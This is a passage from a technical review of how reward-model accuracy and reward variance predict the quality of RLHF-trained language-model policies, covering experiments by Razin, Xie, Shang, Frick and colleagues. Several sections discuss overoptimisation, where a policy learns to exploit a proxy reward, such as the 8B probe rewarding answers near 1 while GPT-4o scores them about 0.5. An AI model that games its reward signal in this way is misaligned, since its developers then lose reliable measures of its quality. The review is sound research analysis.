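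Razin and colleagues normalised in this way, using all 5,000 sampled answers to set the scale. The total variance is then 1, so reward variance is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. Their gold model had a reward variance of 0.256, so about three-quarters of the variance in its scores came from differences between prompts.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number doesn't help. When the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise can make up most of the estimated gradient, and multiplication enlarges the noise as much as the true gradient. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the pattern of results. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts its step size to the gradient of a whole batch, but prompts with low reward variance still contribute almost nothing to that gradient.

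GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which corrects the scale for each prompt separately. But it also gives a meaningless gap of 0.001 as much weight as a real gap of 1 when each is the only difference in its group.

Better supervised fine-tuning is another remedy. Razin and colleagues found in 2023, in experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, that three of seven text-generation datasets had many prompts with near-zero reward variance and poor answers. Raising the learning rate, making sampling more random and adding a bonus for varied output did not solve this. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did help, and on some datasets fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them. This may be another reason why Haque and colleagues' more fluent SFT models tended to gain more from PPO,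 although that study did not measure reward variance.

### Six reward models and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 example answers. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold model to relabel about 33,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for training reward models. They set aside another 8,284 prompts for training the policy.

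Five of the six reward models differed only in where the answers in their training pairs came from. The SFT policy wrote both answers for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the model. The remaining pairs used UltraFeedback's own answers, which other models had written. The sixth reward model was a copy of the gold model with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but removed nearly all the signal on those prompts.

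| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

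On-policy accuracy here is measured on answers from the policy before training, and off-policy accuracy is measured on UltraFeedback's answers. The last column ranks the policies by their gain in gold reward after one epoch. The paper plots these gains without giving their values, but only one order fits all the rank correlations it reports.

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model produced slower progress than training with four reward models that were right on only 62 to 66% of on-policy pairs. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

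One epoch is very early in training, since the full runs lasted six. In the software used for these runs, an epoch covers only half of the prompts. With two answers per prompt, that makes about 8,300 answers, close to the total in each of Haque and colleagues' PPO runs. With longer training, the proxies' gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of overoptimisation, so part of their advantage disappeared. At the same gold reward, policies trained with the accurate reward models also had a lower KL divergence from the SFT model. A developer who stops at a fixed KL divergence may therefore prefer a different reward model from one who stops after a fixed number of steps.

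### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

Off-policy accuracy can be misleading. Of the five trained reward models, the one trained entirely on UltraFeedback's answers had the highest off-policy accuracy, at 76.2%, and would have looked best on an ordinary benchmark. But it had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers, and its policy gained the least of all six. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind also tended to cause overoptimisation.

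Training the reward model only on the policy's own answers gave the highest reward variance and on-policy accuracy, but the 50% and 75% mixtures led to larger policy gains after one epoch. A policy moves away from its starting point during training, and a reward model trained on a wider range of answers may handle this better. The differences could also be noise, since the ranking alone doesn't show how large they were.

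This result supports on-policy testing more strongly than that of Wen and colleagues, who found that accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted PPO results only slightly better than accuracy on RewardBench's answers. Their reward models all learned from the same pairs and differed only in label noise. Here the source of the answers varied, so a difference between the two kinds of accuracy was more likely to appear.

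### How well variance predicted the gains

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch and 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward. The average of variance and accuracy, where accuracy is the mean of on-policy and off-policy accuracy, correlated more strongly with the gain in gold reward, at 0.940.

The correlation of 0.834 comes from only six reward models. If they were independent observations, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.98. The artificial reward model also has a large influence on the result. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together from the first row of the table to the fifth, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. Only the artificial model separates them, because the researchers built it to have perfect accuracy and low variance.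 It also accounts for much of the negative correlation between accuracy and policy gains.

They repeated the experiment three times with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The next table gives Pearson correlations with the gain in gold reward. It also gives the artificial reward model's place among the six, again worked out from the rank correlations.

| Policy and set-up | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined | Place of accurate, low-variance model |
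|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 | 3 |

For the 1-billion-parameter policy, variance alone predicted gold reward much less well than the headline figure suggests. It still predicted proxy reward fairly well (0.66 to 0.94), as expected from the theory. But a faster rise in proxy reward helps only if the reward model ranks answers correctly. The combined measure, which accounts for both variance and accuracy, still predicted gold reward well in three of the four experiments.

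In the exception, the SFT model had been trained on UltraFeedback's answers, so it wrote similar ones. The five trained reward models had similar variance, from 0.685 to 0.755, so variance could explain little of the difference between their policies. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had the second-highest variance of all six, at 0.746, but its on-policy accuracy was only 56.7% and its policy gained the least. It came last in all four experiments, a more consistent result than the slow progress of the policy trained with the perfectly accurate reward model.

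The artificial reward model would probably not lead to slow learning under GRPO, because GRPO's rescaling would almost completely undo the thousandfold shrinkage. PPO doesn't rescale scores for individual prompts. It subtracts a value model's estimate of the average score, and when the gaps between answers are small, errors in that estimate may obscure them. Low variance is therefore probably at least as harmful under PPO as under RLOO, but these experiments don't test that.

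### Four public reward models

The artificial reward model shows that low variance can do harm. To test whether variance also matters among reward models that developers might use, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with RLOO on each of four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Three policies had about 1 billion parameters and three about 3 billion. "SFT" marks the policies that the researchers fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" marks Meta's own models. Each run made one pass through the prompts, and the table gives the average gain in gold reward over three runs.

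| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

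(The scale of the gains depends on the starting policy, so they are comparable only within a row.)

The best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT, where its lead of 0.040 was about three times the standard deviation between runs, but it was the worst of the four for the Instruct version of that model. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was third best for Pythia-1B and best for Pythia-2.8B. The differences in the last row are too small to mean much.

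RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, which made them learn faster, and training with it raised the proxy reward the most. With Llama-3.2-3B SFT, the proxy reward rose by 0.870, about twice as much as with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. But the gold reward rose less, because RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 67% of that policy's answer pairs correctly, compared with 76% for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

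The table also partly supports the use of ordinary benchmarks. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the best policy in four of the six rows, though only narrowly in one, and the lowest-scoring model never did. On-policy accuracy identified the best reward model for three of the four Llama policies, with a tie for first on the other, but not for either Pythia policy. These results fit Malik and colleagues' conclusion that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful training but does not guarantee it. In a later study, Shang and colleagues from the Princeton group try to develop a better measure by weighting each ranking error by how much it harms training.

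Reward models from another family could train these policies successfully. Pythia-1B did best with a reward model built on Google's Gemma, and Pythia-2.8B with one built on Llama. The lineage penalty that Malik and colleagues saw did not obviously appear. This would be consistent with the value model causing the penalty, since RLOO does not use one, but there was no reward model of Pythia's lineage to compare these with.

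The researchers repeated the 1-billion-parameter runs with GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was again best for Pythia-1B (0.131) and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (0.159). But for Llama-3.2-1B SFT, the large lead of RM-Tulu-V2-8B disappeared. Its gain fell from 0.320 to 0.274, and all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290. GRPO's rescaling may have removed an advantage that came from wider score gaps. A developer choosing a reward model for that policy would have drawn different conclusions from the RLOO and GRPO runs, and PPO runs could lead to a third.

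### A 1.7-billion-parameter judge and a more accurate 8-billion-parameter one

A more recent experiment found a similar pattern with a different kind of reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer science questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as using the right formula or giving the correct units. A judge model estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted average of these probabilities is the reward.

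The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a judge's internal activations whether GPT-4o would mark the answer as meeting the criterion. They did not fine-tune the judges themselves. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge that writes its verdicts.

Each judge was then used to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on 1,600 questions, with four answers each. GPT-4o scored the final policies on 100 other questions. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge's verdicts match GPT-4o's, weighting met and unmet criteria equally, and 1 is a perfect match. The last column is the average standard deviation of rewards within a group of four answers near the end of training.

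| Judge | Macro-F1 | Policy score (95% interval) | Spread within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.232 (0.170–0.301) | |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490–0.631) | |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514–0.659) | |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) | 0.0005 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) | 0.102 |

The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o more often than the 1.7B probe but produced a much weaker policy. Its rewards for the policy's answers averaged 1.000 and barely varied within a group. Xie and colleagues suggest that such uniform rewards gave GRPO too little information about which answers were better.

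The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from only eight groups (32 answers) per judge, and the spread is reported for only three of the five judges. The groups also come from step 800, the checkpoint used to compare the policies, whereas Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns the variance before training. By step 800 the policy may have learned to write whatever the 8B probe scored near 1. One of its answers contained repeated chat-formatting text, and GPT-4o scored it 0. A proxy reward of 1.000 alongside a GPT-4o score of 0.506 looks like overoptimisation. If so, the low variance would be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

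GRPO also complicates the link to the theorem. Standard GRPO would scale a spread of 0.0005 up to the same size as a spread of 0.1, so the updates would not shrink. They would follow tiny differences between scores that are all close to 1, and these differences may have little to do with quality. If so, the policy would move in poor directions rather than too slowly.

Here too, more variance was not enough by itself to produce a better policy. The judge that wrote its verdicts had about three times the spread of the 1.7B probe but matched GPT-4o much less often, and its policy scored 0.594, against 0.643 for the probe's. The intervals for these two scores overlap widely, so the order could be due to chance. The intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes barely overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues report a single training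 run per judge, and Razin and colleagues' repeated runs show that the same reward model can give noticeably different results each time.

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy as macro-F1, using probes trained on 2,400 labelled answers, but they refitted the 1.7B probe on 500 answers for the reinforcement learning runs. The larger judges' advantage in accuracy was small, and it may have differed for the probes that supplied the rewards.

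A blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers confirmed that training with the 1.7B probe had improved the policy. A member of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer 72 times and the untrained policy's 6 times, with the rest tied or unclear. Nobody compared the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes in this way, so their ranking depends on GPT-4o's judgments, which the probes had learned to predict.

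## Thirteen reward models on 1B to 3B policies, and which errors hurt

A reward model loses as much accuracy for ranking two terrible answers in the wrong order as for ranking a terrible answer above a good one. Shang and colleagues worked out mathematically which ranking mistakes limit how good a policy becomes, and used the result to define a new version of accuracy. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which they trained with RLOO, not PPO.

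### How an answer gains probability

The theory covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. It uses a "linear softmax" policy, which computes a number for each answer as a weighted sum of that answer's features, then turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Training changes only the weights and, as in Razin and colleagues' proofs, takes infinitely small steps with exact gradients. In the simplest version, each answer has its own separate feature, and the policy is the same as the tabular policy in those proofs.

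Suppose training raises the number for answer y by a tiny amount δ. The probability of y then rises by π(y) × (1 − π(y)) × δ, and every other answer z loses π(z) × π(y) × δ. Adding up the reward gained and lost, the average reward changes by δ × π(y) × (r(y) − average reward). Gradient ascent raises each number in proportion to its effect on the average, so

push on y = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

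The term in brackets is the advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the same formula for multi-step tasks, with an extra factor for how often the policy reaches each state.

The problem comes from the factor π(y), which can give a common answer with a modest advantage a much larger update than a rare answer with a large advantage.

### How a mediocre answer becomes a trap

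In the paper's main example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones each have −1. The policy starts by giving the mediocre answer 50% of the time, the best answer 5% of the time, and one of the bad answers the other 45%, so its average reward is 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.

| | Best | Mediocre | Each bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
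| Starting probability | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Push under the true rewards | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Push if the mediocre answer scores −1 | 0.095 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre answer gets eight times the push of the best one. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first, even though its logit is rising. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the average reward is about 0.8 and training has nearly stopped, because the push on the best answer has dropped to 0.002.

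If a faulty reward model instead gives the mediocre answer −1, the average score falls to −0.9. The best answer is then the only one above average, so its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues ran both versions, and the results matched the table. The policy stalled on the mediocre answer with the true rewards but went straight to the best answer with the faulty ones. The delay grew as they lowered the best answer's starting probability from 15% to 5%. Sampled gradients gave the same pattern as exact ones.

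This error doesn't help immediately. At the start of training with the faulty scores, the true average reward falls slightly because the policy gives up an answer worth 0.8 before it has found the one worth 1. The accurate reward model would therefore do better in a very short run.

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) had already described this trap. It proved that a policy concentrated on a second-best answer needs a time of at least C / (Δ × π(best)) to escape, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best answer and the runner-up and C is a constant. In experiments with six answers and random starting points, unlucky starts took many orders of magnitude longer than lucky ones. Larger steps and normalised gradients didn't help much.

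Shang and colleagues also prove that training can lead the policy into the trap. With the true rewards, the time to reach a near-optimal policy grows at least as fast as π(best)^(−14/13), while with the mediocre answer marked down it grows no faster than π(best)^(−1). If the best answer becomes 1,000 times rarer, the first bound grows about 1,700-fold and the second 1,000-fold. The difference between the two times can therefore grow without limit, but the guaranteed ratio between them grows slowly. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem applies only if the best answer's initial probability is below about one in a million, so the runs that start at 5% fall outside it and are separate evidence of the trap.

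High initial reward variance doesn't prevent this. In the example, the variance starts at 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the faulty ones, yet the faulty ones lead to the best answer sooner. The variance under the true rewards collapses later, when the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

A different algorithm might remove the trap, and with it the benefit of a reward model that underrates decent answers. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, weight each term of the gradient by the product of its advantage and how surprising the answer is. They proved that, for simple policies like these, the time to escape then grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio.

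### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

The push formula gives a way to sort a reward model's mistakes.

Some reward model errors are harmless because the wrong score is still below the policy's average. Suppose a policy's answers to a medical question average 2.0, and the reward model gives an insulting answer 0.5 and an off-topic one −1 when the scores should be swapped. Training still makes both answers less likely. But a wrongly low score for the best answer is harmful, because it would teach the policy to avoid the answer it should learn.

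A mistake about an answer that the policy almost never gives is also harmless, at least for a while. If a reward model overrates sonnets and the question is about arithmetic, the policy will hardly ever write a sonnet, so the inflated score is multiplied by a probability near zero. However, the proof only covers answers whose starting probability is below a very small limit, and that limit shrinks by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, for each unit of training time, which is ten steps at the learning rate in the toy runs. Over a long run the policy may well start writing sonnets, which is often how overoptimisation happens.

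The helpful error is a low score for a common, passable answer, as in the example. A policy that nearly always replies "It depends, consult a professional" might not learn to give proper advice until the reward model gives that reply a low score.

Two kinds of reward model error hurt the policy. If a bad answer scores higher than the best one, the policy will learn the bad answer. The policy can also stall on a bad answer that gets only a middling score, if it produces that answer often.

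Real policies share weights between answers, so Shang and colleagues also analysed answers with overlapping features. If the mediocre and best answers are very similar, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other, and the policy may need a decent score for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. A solution with one slip in the last line is probably similar to the correct solution, so scoring it very low could make the correct solution harder to reach. If the features point in opposite directions, the trap gets worse.

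Which errors hurt also depends on the training method. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-n with a reward model that only marks answers right or wrong. It argues that drawing more samples makes up for correct answers marked wrong, but not for wrong answers marked right. The first claim holds fully only if no wrong answers are accepted. Otherwise, rejecting correct answers raises the share of wrong ones among those accepted. Best-of-n can't get stuck on mediocre answers, so underrating them can't speed it up.

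One experiment outside preference learning fits the idea that removing errors can make things worse. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) trained agents in a simulated environment that sometimes reported success or failure wrongly. The agents reached 45.0% with no corrections, 52.5% when only false failures were corrected, 60.5% when only false successes were corrected, and 55.0% when both were corrected. The drop from 60.5% to 55.0% might be noise, but false successes were clearly the more damaging error in that setting.

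### Partial credit for small policies

The trap also appeared in real language models. Shang and colleagues took 4,000 prompts and added two formatting rules to each, such as "start with a verb" and "begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet". They trained Qwen3-1.7B on these prompts with GRPO, sampling 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each rule followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

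When one rule was much easier for the policy than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy rule, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. Answers that follow only the easy rule are what the theory calls mediocre answers, which are common, earn some reward, and are hard for the policy to move away from. When the policy followed both rules about equally often at the start, either reward worked. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same two patterns with other pairs of rules.

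But under the stricter reward, Qwen learned both the verb and alphabet rules in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it happened to write enough fully correct answers. The policy also learned some pairs of rules of very unequal difficulty together under partial credit, and failed to learn one such pair under the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers tried several pairs and published representative ones, so these results show that the trap exists in small policies but not how common it is.

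### Harm-aware accuracy

Nobody can sort the errors of an ordinary reward model exactly, since that would require the true rewards. But anyone can check whether a rejected answer scores below the policy's average, which takes only a few sampled answers per prompt. Shang and colleagues used 10. Their harm-aware accuracy counts an example as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the chosen answer, policy's average score)

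It forgives a wrong ranking whenever every rejected answer scores below what the policy already earns. Four invented pairs show the difference:

| Chosen | Rejected | Policy's average | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | correct | correct |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | correct | correct |
| −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | wrong | correct |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | wrong | wrong |

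Ordinary accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. In the third pair, training pushes both answers down, so their order hardly matters, but in the fourth it pushes the rejected answer up.

Harm-aware accuracy leaves out some serious mistakes. If the chosen answer in the third pair is excellent, its score of −1.0 is one of them. A reward model that scored every test answer below the policy's own average would get 100%, even if it ranked them all backwards.

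The gap between harm-aware and ordinary accuracy also depends on how good the policy is compared with the test answers. With a strong policy, many test answers score below the policy's average, so harm-aware accuracy excuses many errors. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one reward model's ordinary accuracy was 80.6% and its harm-aware accuracy was 92.0%. The new measure can't add much for a policy as weak as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model without fine-tuning. With that policy, harm-aware accuracy was identical to ordinary accuracy for ten of the 13 reward models and at most 0.4 points higher for the others.

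### The thirteen reward models

The reward models came from several developers. Two had no RewardBench 2 score, and the rest ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. About 9,800 prompts came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM served as the gold model. Each RLOO run went through the prompts twice, generating four answers per prompt each time. This produced about 78,000 answers, nearly ten times as many as in Haque and colleagues' PPO runs. The KL coefficient was 0.01, and the program normalised the scores in every batch to reduce the effect of differences in scale between reward models. There were three runs for each combination, or 156 in total.

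The next table shows the Spearman correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in gold reward, calculated from the published results. The first two kinds use 500 of the training prompts, and the third uses RewardBench 2 prompts from every domain except Ties. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
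| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better for one policy, somewhat better for another, and about the same for the other two. None of its coefficients is large. With 13 reward models, a coefficient has to reach about 0.55 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so even the 0.39 could be luck.

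The researchers also calculated regret, the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by picking the most accurate reward model. If the best reward model gives a gain of 0.40 and the chosen one gives 0.30, the regret is 25%.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% | 24% |
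| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The zeros depend on very few test pairs. For both Llama policies, GRM-Llama3.2-3B had the highest harm-aware accuracy and was the best choice. It beat the runner-up by two pairs out of 500 for the larger policy and by four for the smaller. It also ranked first for OLMo, by one pair, but was among the worst choices there. Choosing at random would have given an average regret of 25% with the larger Llama policy and 14% with OLMo, so choosing by ordinary accuracy was no better than chance for either.

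### Why RewardBench 2 did worse

The coefficient of −0.89 for OLMo is too large to dismiss as noise. The reward models that agreed with ArmoRM most often on RewardBench 2 prompts gave the OLMo policy the smallest gains. The most accurate, an 8B reward model that Malik and colleagues trained and released, was the worst of the 13 for OLMo. It was also second worst for the smaller Llama policy, although it was built on a Llama model. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate, was second best for OLMo and for the larger Llama policy.

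The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%, so a narrow range can't explain this result. On the training prompts, accuracy ranged only from 77.8% to 86.4%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points for each figure. This narrow range and the error probably account for some of the weak correlations in the first column of the table. The gains for Qwen were also close together, with eight reward models between 2.187 and 2.214.

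Shang and colleagues blame the mismatch between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts. This is plausible and agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewording the test prompts weakened the link with PPO results. But we would expect mismatched prompts to make a test uninformative, not to reverse its ranking. Something else must favour the reward models with low benchmark scores, and the choice of gold model is an obvious possibility.

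Accuracy on RewardBench 2 has also been a poor predictor of policy quality in other work. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On all three benchmarks it tried, the accuracy of those verdicts correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also accounted for the quality of the reasoning correlated much more strongly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.947 on one of the benchmarks.

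### One reward model that ruined two policies

A 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM reward model gave the most extreme results. It ranked 82.8% of the pairs on the training prompts correctly, which placed it in the middle of the 13 reward models. It was the best of them for training OLMo, with a gain of 0.281. But training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it lowered the gold reward by 1.945, while every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy to the original on only 0.9% of prompts. It also badly degraded the Qwen policy, but not the larger Llama one.

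Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the failures. This reward model scored 85.0% on it for the small Llama policy and 85.4% for OLMo. Its RewardBench 2 score was low, but RM-Gemma-2B scored even lower and didn't ruin any policy. The paper doesn't explain the failures. Most likely, the reward model overrates some kind of answer that is missing from the test pairs, and only some policies happen to produce it. If so, no score based on a fixed set of pairs would have revealed the problem, but reading the policy's answers partway through training would have.

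### A different gold model and a GPT judge

ArmoRM is itself a reward model with its own biases, so Shang and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with another gold model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Both measures now worked well, with coefficients of 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy.

However, five of the 13 reward models in that comparison were smaller or differently based versions of the new gold model, and they took the top five places for both policy gain and harm-aware accuracy. Agreement within a model family can produce high correlations that are weak evidence of quality. Among the other eight reward models, the coefficients are 0.50 and 0.67, still higher than with ArmoRM, though eight is a small sample. RM-Gemma-2B dropped from third place under ArmoRM to twelfth under the new gold model, so a reward model's ranking evidently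 depends heavily on which gold model scores the policies.

With a GPT model as judge and one run per combination, harm-aware accuracy again helped most with the smaller Llama policy, where the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.55. The two measures gave practically the same coefficients for the other three policies: near zero for the larger Llama, about −0.2 for OLMo and 0.44 for Qwen. When the smaller Llama policy was trained on a different set of chat prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model, the coefficient was −0.27 for ordinary accuracy and −0.15 for harm-aware accuracy. Overall, harm-aware accuracy was rarely worse than ordinary accuracy, but nearly all of its clear improvements were with the smaller Llama policy.

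The researchers saw similar results with GRPO but did not test PPO. The trap should carry over to PPO, which also samples common answers most often, and this sampling is where the factor π(y) comes from. Harm-aware accuracy is less certain to carry over, because it assumes that training compares each answer with the policy's true average score, whereas PPO compares it with the value model's estimate. If that estimate is too low, PPO can make a below-average answer more likely, and an error that harm-aware accuracy does not penalize would then do harm.

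## Benchmarks checked against the policies they should predict

When Shang and colleagues changed the gold model that scored their policies, one reward model dropped from third place to twelfth. Human votes would settle such disagreements, but collecting enough of them is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected them for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to find out which measures of a reward model predict how much people will like the policy trained with it. They used the results to build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They trained the policies with DPO, not PPO.

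### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes on answers from 20 chatbots, collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, each with 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

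For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models with 7 to 340 billion parameters scored every answer. For each reward model, the top-scoring answer became "chosen" and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became "rejected". A separate copy of Llama was then trained with DPO on each set of pairs. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing these nine policies and three Llama models without the extra training.

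In the table, "votes" is the reward model's accuracy on the human votes and "checkable" is its accuracy on the answers marked by a program. "Chatbot ranking" is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots and the voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Votes | Checkable | Chatbot ranking | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 |
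| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| No extra training | | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 |

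Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Four of the nine trained policies scored below the untrained model, but all four scores lie within the untrained model's interval (1168 to 1187), so training may have had no effect on them. Only the top four are clearly better than the untrained model. Even the largest lead, 38 points, is modest, since on the usual scale it means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

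Reward model size was a poor predictor of policy quality. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy that scored 31 points higher than the one from its 20-billion-parameter model, and the intervals don't overlap. The largest reward model tested produced the lowest-scoring policy.

ArmoRM's result matters for other experiments because Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used ArmoRM as their gold model. The policy trained with it was only 11 points above the untrained one, and their intervals overlapped. ArmoRM agreed with 60.6% of the Chatbot Arena votes, while a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with 59.8%. The votes are hard to predict (a panel of strong language models agreed with only 68.6%), but ArmoRM is still a weak stand-in for the people who use Chatbot Arena.

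### Which measures matched the votes

Plain pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best. Its Pearson correlation with those scores, calculated from the table, is 0.71, compared with about 0.60 for accuracy on the checkable answers. Among the checkable subjects, maths was the best predictor.

Agreement with the voters' ranking of chatbots had almost no correlation with policy quality (about −0.05). Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 chatbots better than any other reward model, yet it was the least accurate on single pairs and the policy trained with it did not improve. A reward model can misjudge many individual answers and still rank the chatbots well because its errors average out over hundreds of comparisons, but the errors remain in the individual pairs that DPO learns from.

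Frick and colleagues also found that, for nearly every measure, a reward model's results in its weakest categories of prompt predicted the votes better than its average over all six categories, which included coding and easy questions. For accuracy, the correlation between the weakest categories and the votes reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. That explanation fits PPO better than their own experiment, in which each reward model labelled a fixed set of answers once, so the policy could not search for the reward model's mistakes. Bad labels in one category could instead have harmed the policy directly, by teaching it the wrong preference there.

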